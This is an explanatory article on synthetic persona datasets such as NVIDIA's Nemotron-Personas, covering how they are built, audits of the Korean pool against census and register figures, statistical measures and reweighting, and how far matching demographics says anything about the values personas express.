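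Developers can add further fields with a few lines of code. NVIDIA's example is a "tech persona", which describes how comfortable someone is with AI and digital tools. In a sample result, a teacher named Megan uses ChatGPT to plan lessons and grades assignments on Sunday evenings. NVIDIA writes that a customised dataset "inherits all the demographic grounding" of the original. That grounding covers Megan's age and job, but no statistic determines how many teachers in the dataset like AI. A developer could add a "political persona" the same way, with no more basis in data.

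### How NVIDIA counts its personas

NVIDIA counts each written text as a persona, so one person can account for six or more. Its US pool has a million records and six million personas. On its collection page, as of late August 2026, it listed ten countries:

| Pool | Records | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| India | 3 million | 21 million |
| Korea | 1 million | 7 million |
| USA | 1 million | 6 million |
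| Japan | 1 million | 6 million |
| Brazil | 1 million | 6 million |
| France | 1 million | 6 million |
| El Salvador | 148,000 | 1 million |
| Singapore | 148,000 | 888,000 |
| Vietnam | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Belgium | 1.2 million | 300,000 |

The pools total about 54.8 million personas from 9.6 million records. The number of distinct people may be smaller, because some pools come in several versions. India's comes in English and in Hindi written in two scripts. Belgium's comes in Dutch, French, German and English, so its 1.2 million records probably describe 300,000 people, each in four languages. That would also explain why it has fewer personas than records.

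According to FinWave Japan's *NVIDIA、日本語AI向け合成データセット2種を公開、金融領域のペルソナ900万件に* (2026), NVIDIA released a finance edition of the Japanese pool on 10 November 2026. It keeps the basic attributes and personal background from the original million records, adds attributes such as income and assets, and raises the number of personas from six million to nine million. The added personas apparently describe the same invented people.

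Japanese banks and insurers advised on the design and reviewed drafts but supplied no customer data. Their advice probably made the personas more plausible, but it doesn't show what share of Japanese people distrust the stock market.

### Where each part of a persona comes from

The table below shows where the parts of a finished Nemotron persona come from. The first six rows apply to the US pool, and the last two cover extra fields in the extended Korean pool.

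| Part of the persona | Source | Frank's version |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, age, location, marital status, education, field of degree, occupation | Statistics, through the graphical model | Married retired electrician, 62, Pittsburgh |
| Name | Statistics on names | Frank Miller |
| Five personality scores | Personality draw | Conscientiousness 72 |
| Personality labels and descriptions | Personality draw, through NVIDIA's fixed tables | "Very high": exceptionally organised |
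| Cultural background, skills, career goals, hobbies | Language model, stage 3 | A pride in careful work, perhaps |
| Professional, finance, healthcare, sports, arts, travel, culinary, concise and detailed personas | Language model, stage 4 | Keeps every receipt in a labelled binder |
| Korea: housing, income bracket, smoking, drinking, blood pressure | Statistics | – |
| Korea: family persona | Language model | – |

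Any values a persona holds therefore come from the personality draw and the language model. In the extended Korean pool, NVIDIA describes the general-purpose persona field as covering "lifestyle, values, and personality traits". The language model writes this field, which is the only one of the 51 whose description mentions values.

### What a model adds when it fills in the blanks

NVIDIA fixes the demographics and asks a model for the rest of the person, while Amidei and colleagues ran a similar process in reverse. They gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire and asked for a person to match, including age, gender, race, religion, politics, sexual orientation, occupation and location. They used 826 sets of answers and repeated the exercise ten times per model.

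Every model received the same answers, so any difference between the resulting populations came from the models. The differences were enormous.

| Share of invented people | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 26% | 91% | 88% | 22% | 0% |
| White | 99% | 89% | 62% | 99% | 100% |
| Agnostic | 85% | 91% | 100% | 37% | 23% |
| Conservative | 0% | 0% | 1% | 43% | 33% |

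Each model was also very consistent from one run to the next. The invented people averaged 28 to 32 years old, lived mostly in big American cities, and worked in fields such as technology, finance and design. None was Muslim or Jewish. The narrow range of average ages fits NVIDIA's finding that models can't reproduce a population's ages on their own.

When Amidei and colleagues gave the personas the questionnaire again, the personas' scores were close to the original ones. A developer who checked only personality would have concluded that these populations were fine.

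The researchers then changed the answers to push one trait to its maximum. At maximum neuroticism, the share of progressives rose from 35% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At maximum psychoticism, the share of LGBTQ+ people rose from 30% to 94% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 99% for Claude. Psychologists associate this trait with aggression and antisocial behaviour. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking it to being LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models are reproducing a harmful stereotype.

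There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to Nemotron-Personas. The models are old. The questionnaire answers came from GPT-4o playing Spanish students, so there was no real population to compare against. Psychoticism isn't one of the Big Five. The researchers explicitly asked for race, religion and politics, whereas NVIDIA doesn't ask for them in its prompts and warns against stereotypes.

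NVIDIA fixes attributes such as sex before the model writes, which also keeps the model from skewing them. The model can't turn a pool that is half female into one that is 91% female. But the US pool has no field for race, religion, politics or sexual orientation, so whatever the texts imply about them comes from the model, which sees five personality descriptions as it writes, including one for neuroticism. If current models still associate anxious people with progressive politics, the anxious personas will lean left, whatever state they live in.

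### Starting from real survey records

To create the 1,586 personas in *PERSONA*, Castricato and colleagues started with individual records from the American Community Survey instead of building a graphical model from tables. If a real 45-year-old in coastal Alaska fishes for a living, one record contains all three attributes, so the researchers don't have to assume how location relates to occupation.

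Castricato and colleagues first sampled a set of attributes from the survey's records and asked GPT-4 whether the profile was consistent. If it wasn't, they drew another. They then added Big Five traits using probabilities from a standard questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory-2. Core values, quirks and mannerisms came from a list they had compiled by hand. Finally, GPT-4 filled in open-ended categories such as lifestyle. The finished personas have up to 33 attributes.

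GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the profiles, even though a complete record from one real person can't contain contradictions, apart from survey errors. Either the construction of the profiles introduced contradictions, or GPT-4 rejected some people who were merely unusual. Rejecting unusual people would matter for small groups. If 2% of real people had some surprising combination of attributes and GPT-4 rejected half of them, their share of the final pool would fall to about 1.1%. Castricato and colleagues found that their pool's demographics correlated strongly with census data, but comparing one attribute at a time wouldn't reveal the loss of rare combinations.

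The pool is also small, with 1,586 records. A group that makes up 1% of Americans gets about 16 personas, while NVIDIA's million US records would contain about 10,000. The intact records may be more useful than a million approximate ones for studying common differences between people, but there are too few of them to cover occupations or small towns.

Neither route takes a persona's values from the census. The American Community Survey doesn't ask about religion, ideology or party, so the *PERSONA* profiles, which include all three, must have gained them in a later step. The main difference is that Castricato and colleagues added values on purpose. In principle, a critic can read a hand-made list and object that it has too few religious values or too many liberal ones, which is much harder when the values exist only as the tendencies of a language model. But sampling from a list doesn't ensure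 that each value is as common among the personas as it is among Americans. If "family comes first" were one of fifty entries drawn with equal probability, 2% of the personas would hold it, however many Americans do.

Castricato and colleagues print two complete personas. One is a 73-year-old retired manager, a woman born in the Philippines, with a degree and an income of $178,900. The other is a ten-year-old Californian girl from a Spanish-speaking household. Their survey attributes differ widely, but the attributes written by the model are similar. The woman is "active and outdoorsy" and spends her free time gardening or reading, while the girl is "active and curious" and spends hers drawing or reading. Two examples prove little, but we would expect this similarity when the same model fills in the same blanks for every persona.

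## How closely finished pools match official statistics

Two audits in 2026 compared NVIDIA's million Korean records with official statistics. Bae found about three times too many women among machine operators. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) found that the pool's mix of sex, age and province was close to what a random draw from the census would produce. Both findings can be right because the audits compared different attributes.

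### Two ways to measure a match

Total variation distance (TVD) compares two sets of shares over the same categories. Take the difference in each category, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

TVD = ½ × Σ |share in the pool − official share|

Here is the calculation for age in the Korean pool, with shares from Song and Hong.

| Age | Pool (%) | Resident register, April 2026 (%) | Difference |
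|---|---|---|---|
| 19–29 | 14.55 | 13.74 | +0.81 |
| 30–39 | 14.97 | 15.19 | −0.22 |
| 40–49 | 17.56 | 17.08 | +0.48 |
| 50–59 | 19.88 | 19.57 | +0.31 |
| 60–69 | 17.87 | 18.11 | −0.24 |
| 70 and over | 15.17 | 16.30 | −1.13 |

The absolute differences add up to 3.19 percentage points. That sum counts each surplus twice, because a surplus in one category means an equal shortfall across the others. The distance is therefore half the sum, about 1.6 points or 0.016.

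The distance, 1.6 points, is also the most that the share of any group made up of these age bands can differ between the two sources. The difference is that large for the three over-represented bands combined, which make up 51.99% of the pool and 50.39% of the register.

Cramér's V measures something else, the strength of the association between two attributes within a single table. It runs from 0, where knowing one attribute gives no help in guessing the other, to 1, where one attribute settles the other. The invented town from the first section will do as an example. Its four cells hold 30% (under 50 with a degree), 30% (under 50 without), 10% (older with a degree) and 30% (older without). If age and education were unrelated, the town's totals would imply 24%, 36%, 16% and 24%. V compares the two:

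V = √( Σ (actual − expected)² ÷ expected ÷ m )

where m is one less than the number of categories in the attribute that has fewer of them, here 2 − 1 = 1. Each cell is off by 0.06, so the sum is 0.0036/0.24 + 0.0036/0.36 + 0.0036/0.16 + 0.0036/0.24 = 0.0625, and V is 0.25.

If a builder draws age and education separately from the town's totals, the pool has V = 0. The distance is zero for age alone and for education alone, but 0.12 across the four age-by-education cells.

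Bae tests a pool by dividing its V by the V of an official table. A ratio of 1 means the association is as strong in the pool as in the country, and Bae flags anything below 0.7, which is a rule of thumb. V has no direction, so a pool could pass even if it links the wrong categories.

### The Korean pool, one attribute at a time

Bae measured a distance of 0.0006 for sex, which means the share of women differs from the official figure by 0.06 percentage points. Provincial shares are off by the same amount on average, and the age distribution is also close.

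Other attributes fit less well even on their own. The pool's share of people with bachelor's degrees is 7.1 points too high, and its share with graduate degrees is 2.4 points too high. Bae also reports that the share of unmarried people is 9.3 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with a later comparison in the same audit, where marital status by sex is never off by more than 2.9 points. Presumably the two comparisons use different reference tables.

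Small cells also contain oddities. When Bae split the pool by province, sex and single year of age, every province had too many 99-year-old men and no men at some ages between 90 and 97. This hardly matters for most uses, but a developer who wants data about very old people would soon encounter it.

### Attributes in combination

Bae then tested six combinations of attributes, chosen by starting from the independence assumption that NVIDIA disclosed for occupation. Bae built the reference tables for military service and names from published rates and rules, so those two ratios are rougher than the rest.

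| Combination | V in pool | V in reference | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation class | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 | Flagged, but sensitive to coding |
| Field of study and occupation class | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 | Fail |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 | Fail |
| Sex, age and being in the labour force | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 | Pass, with gaps |
| Birth year, sex and given name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 | Pass |
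| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 | Pass |

The sex split by occupation is the result most likely to matter to someone generating data. These are the women's shares behind it:

| Occupation class | Official (%) | Pool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine operators | 9.7 | 29.3 |
| Craft workers | 11.1 | 24.9 |
| Managers | 18.8 | 39.5 |
| Professionals | 48.3 | 49.0 |
| Elementary (unskilled) workers | 51.4 | 42.7 |
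| Clerical workers | 52.8 | 40.9 |
| Service workers | about 69 | 59.0 |

In the three occupational classes that men dominate, women's share of personas is 2.1 to 3.0 times the official figure. In clerical, elementary and service work, it is 8 to 12 percentage points below the official figure. Sex and occupation are still linked, since women's share ranges from 25% to 59% across the classes, but the link is much weaker than in the official statistics.

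Field of study and occupation are nearly unrelated in the pool. Bae compared it with about 11,800 people in Korea's survey of recent graduates. In the survey, 83% of education graduates worked in professional jobs, compared with 40% in the pool. For computing and communications graduates, the figures were 65% and 26%. Among engineering graduates, 19% in the survey did clerical work, compared with 44% in the pool.

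Some difference is expected because the survey covers people shortly after graduation, while the pool covers adults of all ages. But the gaps didn't shrink when Bae kept only four-year graduates aged 23 to 26 in the pool. Changes in the job market since the 2018 survey might explain a few points, but are very unlikely to explain forty.

The military result is the most lopsided. Korean men must serve, usually in their early twenties. Bae estimates from register counts and conscription records that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are in service at any time. In the pool, 1.13% of men aged 19 to 25 are on active duty. The pool's age band is wider, but even if no man served after 22, about 15% of men in that band would be in service, some thirteen times the pool's share. The pool's share peaks at 1.70% among men aged 31 to 35. NVIDIA may have modelled only career soldiers, who keep serving at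 those ages. The field records only whether someone is on active duty, while Korean practice distinguishes six statuses, including reservists and men exempt from service.

A user who ignores these problems can get wrong predictions about real people. Bae trained a simple statistical model on the pool to predict a worker's occupation class from sex, age band and education, then applied it to 816 employed people in the 2025 Korean General Social Survey. On pool records that Bae had held back, the predicted mix of occupations almost exactly matched the actual one, with a distance of 0.001. On the real respondents the distance was 0.159, so about 16 in 100 workers would have to change class to make the two mixes agree. Sampling noise would explain only a few percentage points of that gap.

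### The checks that passed

Bae chose two of the six combinations in advance as controls, which the pool should pass if the method is fair. The pool passed on both given names and marital status by sex. Old-fashioned names such as Young-ja and Jeong-ja account for 14% of personas born before 1950 and 0.25% of those born between 1990 and 2007. The four most common surnames are within half a percentage point of their shares in the 2015 census.

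NVIDIA's sources tabulate these combinations directly, and the company probably sampled from those tables. The controls therefore provide little evidence about how the pipeline handles combinations it had to piece together, but they do show that it preserves a joint distribution when the builder has a table for it. The language model also had to preserve the names, because Bae extracted them from the written persona texts.

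The labour-force result shows a weakness in the method itself, because an association can have the right strength overall and still be wrong for one of the largest groups in the country. The ratio of 1.09 passes comfortably, but 44% of the pool's men aged 60 and over are in the labour force, against 58% in official statistics, and the rate for women of that age is also about 13 points too low.

### How much depends on coding the jobs

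The Korean pool stores occupations as 2,120 different free-text job descriptions, while the official table has nine classes. Somebody has to assign each description to a class, and the sex result depends partly on who does it.

Bae first used pattern-matching rules, which covered 96% of records and gave the ratio of 0.58. Three language models then classified 757 of the labels, agreeing closely with each other but only moderately with the rules. Bae, a native Korean speaker, then reviewed the same 757 labels against the official classification and could see the automated answers while doing so. With the codes from this review, the ratio rises to 0.713 or 0.725, depending on how Bae treats the labels that the review left out. Both values are just above the 0.7 cut-off, so the flag no longer applies.

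A few common jobs account for much of the difference. The rules and all three models put the pool's 28,754 building guards in the service class, but the current classification lists them as elementary workers. The farming class shrinks from 2,192 records under the rules to 104 under Bae's review.

The flag is weak evidence either way, because it changes with the coding and depends on an arbitrary cut-off. The shares behind it are more reliable. Women are 29% of machine operators under both codings, and the excess in the male-dominated classes remained after Bae adjusted for the ages of people in each class. Bae also found that randomly reassigning up to 20% of the labels never raised the ratio above 0.7. That check is weaker than it looks, because random errors tend to weaken an association and so shouldn't be expected to raise the ratio.

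A second coder working blind would help more than further statistics, and Bae suggests one.

### The same test in other countries

Bae ran a simpler check on seven of NVIDIA's national pools, measuring how often women's share of a group falls outside 0.8 to 1.25 times the official share.

| Pool | Groups outside the range | A large gap in women's share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| USA | 5 of 10 occupations | Construction labourers, +46.5 |
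| Korea | 4 of 9 occupation classes | Machine operators, +19.6 |
| India | 4 of 8 occupation classes | Service and sales workers, +44.1 |
| Singapore | 4 of 7 occupation classes | Service and sales workers, −29.3 |
| Japan | 2 of 7 industries | Agriculture and forestry, +14.6 |
| Brazil | 1 of 6 occupation classes | Construction and craft workers, +6.2 |
| France | 0 of 6 occupation classes | Artisans, −5.9 |

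Women make up about half of the American construction labourers in the pool, 12.5 times their official share of roughly 4%. Their share is 18.5 points too high among software developers and 26 points too low among customer service representatives.

Bae warns against reading the table as a ranking. France has six broad groups, and errors are harder to see in broad groups. When Bae merged the American, Korean and Indian classes into six, Korea fell from four flags to two, India from four to two and the US from five to four. Japanese records describe industries and career stages instead of occupations. The results also depend on the reference used. Seven of the eight Indian classes fall outside the range, instead of four, when measured against India's 2011 census, which NVIDIA cites as its source. Brazil's reference dates from 2018. Bae presents the exercise as showing that the method can be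 used in other countries, and recommends that researchers from each country do the proper audits.

Even with those caveats, the problem extends beyond Korea and beyond calibrated pools. Bae tested Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas built from web text, and got a ratio of 0.35 for sex and occupation. That figure rests on only 1,591 personas and four occupations, because most of the sampled texts didn't make both sex and job clear.

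### Which official figures?

Song and Hong examined how the match depends on the official count used. They compared the same million Korean records with several official counts, using only sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, which make 204 cells.

| Reference | Distance from the pool |
|---|---|
| Census, November 2024, Korean nationals | 0.0056 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.0075 |
| Resident register, October 2024 | 0.0083 |
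| Census, November 2025, Korean nationals | 0.0139 |
| Census, November 2024, including foreign residents | 0.0142 |
| Resident register, April 2026 | 0.0181 |

The register counts citizens at their registered address, including those studying or working abroad. The census counts people where they usually live, and its total includes foreigners who have stayed three months or more. Both sources are official and correct. In late 2024, the census of nationals and the census total were 0.0131 apart, more than twice the distance between the pool and the closer of the two.

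The date of the register matters about as much. Between January 2025 and April 2026 the register shifted by 0.0160, mostly because Korea is ageing quickly. The pool appears to be 1.13 points short of people aged 70 and over when compared with the April 2026 register, but only 0.03 points short when compared with the January 2025 one. Someone who used only the later register might have attributed the shortfall to the generator.

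To judge whether such distances are large, Song and Hong calculated two reference values. A pool that matched every total but drew sex, age and province separately would be 0.0520 from the register. A pool of a million records drawn at random from the true joint distribution would still be about 0.0051 away because of sampling noise. In 95% of such draws, the distance would be between 0.0045 and 0.0057, a range that includes the actual pool's 0.0056.

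They also convert distances into survey sizes. The margin of error of a simple random survey of n people is about 0.98/√n, which equals 0.0181 when n is about 2,900 and 0.0056 when n is about 30,000. So against the April register, a million personas describe the country's composition about as accurately as a simple random survey of 2,900 people. Adding more personas from the same source wouldn't improve this, because the gap comes from composition rather than chance.

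The 2024 census table is a plausible source for the pool because the two match closely. Song and Hong do not claim that it is the source, because they tried only a few candidates. NVIDIA's card names the statistics office but not the table or its date.

The pool matches official statistics less closely at finer detail. With single years of age there are 2,754 cells, 25 of them empty in the pool, and the distance from even the best reference rises to 0.0371. Song and Hong allow about 0.017 to 0.018 for sampling noise at that level of detail, less than half of the distance.

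### Repairing a pool with weights

A developer who finds a mismatch can correct the shares without regenerating any records, by giving each record a weight and drawing heavily weighted records more often. Pollsters have used the two standard ways of setting these weights for decades.

Cell poststratification weights each record by its cell's official share divided by that cell's share of the pool. In the invented town, older graduates make up 10% of residents but 16% of a pool built from totals alone, so each gets a weight of 10/16 = 0.625. Younger graduates get 30/24 = 1.25. The four weighted cells then match the official shares exactly, by construction. The method needs the full joint table, and it fails if the pool has no records in a cell, because there is nothing to weight.

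Raking needs only the marginals. It reweights records one attribute at a time and repeats until every marginal matches its target. For the Korean pool and the April 2026 register, it might begin with age, giving personas aged 70 and over a weight of 16.30/15.17 = 1.07 and those aged 19 to 29 a weight of 0.94. Reweighting by province then shifts the age shares slightly, so the cycle repeats. But raking can't create an association that the pool lacks. In the town example, the marginals already match, so every weight stays at 1 and the 12-point error remains.

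Song and Hong applied raking and poststratification to the Korean pool. Raking cut the pool's distance to the April 2026 register from 0.0181 to 0.0073, with weights between 0.91 and 1.09. Poststratification cut it to zero with weights between 0.87 and 1.24, which worked because the smallest of the 204 cells held 246 records. Both corrections are mild, with weights well inside the range of 0.7 to 1.5 that Korean rules allow for election polls. Raking also made the choice of register month less important. Across 19 months, the gap between the smallest and largest distance fell from 0.0147 to 0.0027.

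Weights correct only the attributes used to compute them. Song and Hong's weights leave occupation, education and marital status unchanged, as well as the persona texts and any opinions a model later infers from them. Bae recommends reweighting by official labour-force shares for anything that involves jobs. This is feasible for machine operators, where women would get a weight of about 0.33 and men about 1.28. It is harder for young soldiers, because each of the few in the pool would need a weight of about 13. A generator would then repeatedly sample the same personas, whose texts may describe career soldiers instead of conscripts.

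Finer combinations also leave some groups with few records. If a user groups the Korean pool by sex, age band, province, education and occupation, 89,215 records fall into groups of fewer than five. Real populations have small groups too, but here a user may mistake three invented people for evidence about a kind of person.

### Error or correction?

The independence assumption that NVIDIA disclosed doesn't explain well why so many women in the pool operate machines. If sex and field of study each shift the odds of a job separately, each should keep its own link to occupation. The example of computing graduates in the previous section even suggested that such a model would exaggerate the difference between men and women. Bae found that the difference was too small and that the link between field and job had almost disappeared. The American card lists sex among the attributes that occupation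 depends on, yet half of the construction labourers in the American pool are women.

Bae offers three explanations: NVIDIA may have designed the pool this way, the language model may have drifted towards bland averages after training on human feedback, or the sampling software's default settings may be responsible. NVIDIA's description of its pipeline makes the language model a less likely cause, because each persona already has an occupation before the model is told to avoid stereotypes. A model could still have helped produce the tables, as one did when NVIDIA split India's occupation groups into job titles.

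That leaves intention and accident, and the shares alone can't separate them. Women are about 44% of the pool's workers. Suppose a designer who dislikes stereotypes moves every occupation halfway from its official share towards 44%. Machine operators go from 10% women to 27%, and service workers from 69% to 57%. The pool has 29% and 59%. Now suppose instead that a fault makes the software ignore sex for half of all workers. The result is the same table. (Neither story fits managers or clerical workers as well, so the truth is messier than both.)

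Deliberately raising the share of women would be defensible, because a model trained on thousands of workplace dialogues in which nine machine operators in ten are men may come to treat the job as male. The extra women do no harm if a developer only wants varied examples, but they give an unrepresentative sample to a developer who wants to know how machine operators would react to a change in shift rules. Bae adds that Korean workers have a stake in how a widely reused dataset depicts them. The audit treats the gap as a loss of fidelity and deliberately gives no verdict on fairness.

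The rest of the evidence suggests an accident. A designer aiming for balance would be unlikely to cut women's share of clerical work from 53% to 41%. Sending computing graduates into clerical jobs or removing conscripts from the army doesn't correct any obvious stereotype either. This doesn't prove that the sex split was accidental, since a company could make a deliberate adjustment in one place and a mistake in another. NVIDIA could settle the question by publishing the Korean occupation tables and the sampler's settings. Its open-source American example should at least let an outsider build a pool and count the women in construction jobs.

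### What providers should disclose

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used synthetic personas with language models, all from major AI conferences between 2023 and early 2025. Only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. Some 43% targeted a "general population" without defining it further, and about half mentioned no demographic attributes in the main text. A third reused an existing persona dataset unchanged, so a flaw in a popular dataset can affect many studies without anyone rechecking it.

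The undefined population is the most basic of these problems, because it rules out any check. Measuring a pool's distance from official statistics means comparing its shares with those in a reference table. If a study's personas stand for people in general, nobody can say which table to use.

The reviewed studies all predate NVIDIA's pools, whose cards give far more detail than most of those studies did. The two Korean audits still found gaps. Song and Hong want providers to state which statistics they used, the reference date, the population definition, and how they allocated people to joint cells. Bae wants providers to list each independence assumption in machine-readable form, note whether anyone validated the joint distribution, and say when a field merges several official categories. Batzner and colleagues ask for the complete dataset, the distributions of its attributes, and clear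 labels on the parts a language model wrote. Greco and colleagues, who build NVIDIA's software, warn that samplers don't guarantee a match with a real population, and advise auditing the records a pipeline rejects as well as those it keeps.

For the Korean pool, this is what each kind of disclosure would resolve:

| Disclosure | Open question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Table, reference date and population definition | Does the mix of sex, age and province come from the 2024 census of nationals? |
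| Factors behind each field, and whether anyone checked the joint distribution | Did NVIDIA ever compare occupation with sex or field of study? |
| Merged categories | Does "active duty" include conscripts? |
| Deliberate departures from official figures | Did NVIDIA intend the flatter sex split? |
| Rejected records | Did the writing stage lose some kinds of people more often than others? |

The last two matter especially to people building alignment data, who may accept a departure from the census as long as they know about it. No card can cover later changes in the population, so Song and Hong advise users to repeat the comparison with current figures whenever they use a pool.

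## What a demographic match implies about values

Even if NVIDIA published everything the auditors asked for, repaired the occupation tables and released a Korean pool that matched every official count, a developer would still need to know how far to trust the opinions its personas express. Part of the answer comes from using algebra to split the error in a pool's average opinion into a part that depends on who the personas are and a part that depends on how they answer.

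### Splitting the error in two

Take a value scored from 0 to 1, such as support for a higher state pension, with 1 for people who want it and 0 for people who don't. Divide the adults into cells. Four numbers describe each cell:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The cell's share of the real population |
| q | The cell's share of the pool |
| t | The true average answer of the real people in the cell |
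| m | The average answer of the personas in the cell |

The population's average is Σ p × t and the pool's is Σ q × m, where Σ adds up all the cells. Subtract the population's average from the pool's, then add and subtract Σ q × t, and the difference becomes

error = Σ (q − p) × t + Σ q × (m − t)

The first sum is the *composition error*, which would remain if the personas in every cell answered exactly as the real people there do. The second sum is the *answer error*, which would remain if every share were correct.

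Calibration changes only q. Setting q equal to p in every cell makes the composition error zero but leaves the gaps between m and t unchanged. No census table could close those gaps, because t is an average of opinions, which censuses don't record.

The total variation distance caps the composition error. The error reaches that cap when everyone in the over-represented cells holds a value and nobody else does. For the Korean pool, measured against the April 2026 register on sex, age and province, the cap is 1.81 percentage points. Song and Hong note that this figure limits the bias in a survey answer only if personas and real people in the same cell answer alike on average, which they didn't test.

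The cap is usually higher than the actual error, since cells rarely disagree that completely. If every cell's true average lies between 40% and 60%, the composition error can't exceed the distance times 20 points. For the Korean pool, that is 0.0181 × 20, or about 0.4 points. The answer error has no comparable cap. If all the personas want the higher pension and none of the real people do, it reaches 100 points, however closely the demographics match.

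### A good total made of bad groups

In an invented country, 30% of adults are over 60. Of these, 60% want the higher pension, against 40% of everyone else. Here are two flawed pools:

| | Over 60 | Everyone else | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% of adults, 60% in favour | 70% of adults, 40% in favour | **46%** |
| Right shares, wrong answers | 30% of personas, 90% in favour | 70% of personas, 30% in favour | **48%** |
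| Wrong shares, right answers | 35% of personas, 60% in favour | 65% of personas, 40% in favour | **47%** |

The calibrated pool has an answer error of 0.30 × 0.30 − 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.02. Its older personas are 30 points too favorable and the rest are 10 points not favorable enough, so these errors nearly cancel. The uncalibrated pool has a composition error of 0.05 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.01.

Both pools would pass a check that compared only the totals, but the calibrated pool triples the gap between the age groups, from 20 points to 60. This hardly matters for estimating national support, but it matters a lot to someone who generates preference labels one persona at a time, because nine in ten labels from older personas would favour the pension.

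Reweighting the calibrated pool to correct its average makes the pool worse. Cutting the over-60s to 26.7% of the pool brings the average to exactly 46%, but it also makes the age distribution wrong, and both groups still differ from real people as much as before.

### Right margins, missing people

Suppose that half of all adults are married and half own their home. All married homeowners want lower inheritance tax, and nobody else does. In the real population the two attributes tend to go together, so 40% of adults have both, 40% have neither, 10% are married but don't own a home, and 10% own a home but aren't married. A builder who knows only the two totals and draws the attributes separately puts 25% of personas in each of these four groups.

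In the population, 40% want lower inheritance tax, compared with 25% in the pool. Every persona answers correctly, so the whole 15-point gap is composition error. As with age and education in the invented town, the distance is zero for each attribute alone but 0.30 across the four cells. The distance therefore caps composition error only when it is measured over the cells that matter for the value in question.

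This is the only kind of error that better official tables can fix. The Korean pool has more of this error in jobs than in sex, age and province. Women's share of its machine operators is about 20 percentage points too high, so if female and male operators differed by 20 points on a question about shift work, the operators' average would be off by about 4 points before any language model answered.

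Some researchers use sampling methods that remove the correlations between attributes. In *silicon sampling*, a language model answers a survey in place of human respondents. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) draws each profile attribute independently from its marginal distribution, and notes that every simulated subgroup therefore has the national mix of every other attribute. Its profiles include both party and ideology, so a simulated Republican is as likely to be liberal as a simulated Democrat.

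### Right averages, missing disagreement

In the next case both errors are zero and the pool is still badly wrong.

The variance of people's scores on a value is their average squared distance from the mean. It is the sum of the variance between the averages of demographic groups and the variance within the groups. Statisticians say that demographics "explain" the part between groups. Suppose scores on a 0-to-100 scale follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so the variance is 400. If demographics explain 10% of it, 40 lies between groups and 360 within them.

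If a language model gives every persona its group's average, the national average and every group's average will be right, but the pool will have almost no strong supporters or strong opponents. The pool's variance is 40, which is a standard deviation of 6.3. In the real population, about 67,000 people in every million score above 80, compared with about one persona in a pool of a million if the group averages also follow a bell curve.

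The algebra does show this when applied to a different question. If each person is scored 1 when they are above 80 and 0 otherwise, the answer error is nearly 7 points. So "the right answers for each group" must mean the right spread of answers as well as the right average.

If every persona gives its group's most common answer on a yes-or-no value, the total can also be wrong. In the pension example, all the over-60s say yes and everyone else says no, so support in the pool is 30% instead of 46%. The personas would still look good on a test that compared them with individuals, because 60% of people in each group hold their group's majority view.

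Any method that returns its best guess for each person loses some of the disagreement among people, whether or not it uses a language model. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models kept more of the spread in people's answers than a random forest, a conventional statistical predictor (0.84 to 0.85 on the study's measure, against 0.72). Other setups lose far more, and in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) the simulated samples kept about 24% of the real standard deviation on World Values Survey questions.

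The loss is avoidable in principle, because personas in the same cell could disagree with each other as much as real people do. NVIDIA's random personality scores make personas in a cell differ, but don't guarantee that they differ on the right questions or by the right amount.

### How much demographics explain

The 10% in that example is a realistic figure, and perhaps a high one for some kinds of question.

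Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analyzed ten datasets in which several people had rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They predicted each rating from the recorded information about the rater, with a separate baseline for each text so that the personal variables could explain only differences between people. Those variables explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance, while the texts explained as much as 70%. At least a quarter of the variance was explained by neither.

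The top figure came from toxicity ratings of 106,000 online comments, and the predictors went well beyond census variables to include politics, media habits and attitudes to technology. Hu and Collier removed one variable at a time from a sample of that dataset and found that race mattered most (2.4 points of explained variance), while age and gender mattered very little (0.4 points each). Persona pools match age and sex best. The ranking differs for other tasks, since age was the most useful variable for predicting politeness ratings. Removing one variable also understates its importance when others overlap with it.

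The regressions also assume no interactions between attributes, and Hu and Collier call them a weak baseline for that reason. A better predictor would explain somewhat more. Judging whether a tweet is toxic is also not quite the same as holding a value, although toxicity ratings are common in safety data.

The results are very different for survey questions about politics. In the 2012 American National Election Studies, a large face-to-face survey, the personal variables explained 72% of the variance in presidential vote among 2,728 respondents. For 21 other questions, they explained between 22% and 66%, with the highest figure for approval of the president's handling of the economy and a low one (24%) for whether gay couples should be allowed to adopt. But these profiles again included attitudes and behaviour, and much of the 72% is probably due to variables that already measured respondents'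 politics.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) provides the closest evidence on values outside American elections by calculating how well a perfect predictor could do. Using 462,000 records from the World Values Survey, Ziaei grouped respondents whose written profiles were identical apart from exact age and measured how much answers varied within each group. The profiles covered country, age, sex, religion, trust in other people, involvement in community life and two broad value scores. For each of six questions in 12 countries, Ziaei then calculated how much the answers would vary if every persona gave its profile's average answer.

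On average, 0.31 of the standard deviation remained, which is about a tenth of the variance and close to the invented example. The figure was 0.47 for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 0.30 for confidence in the government, and 0.08 for the importance of family, on which nearly everyone agrees. By country, it ranged from 0.20 in Brazil to 0.41 in the US.

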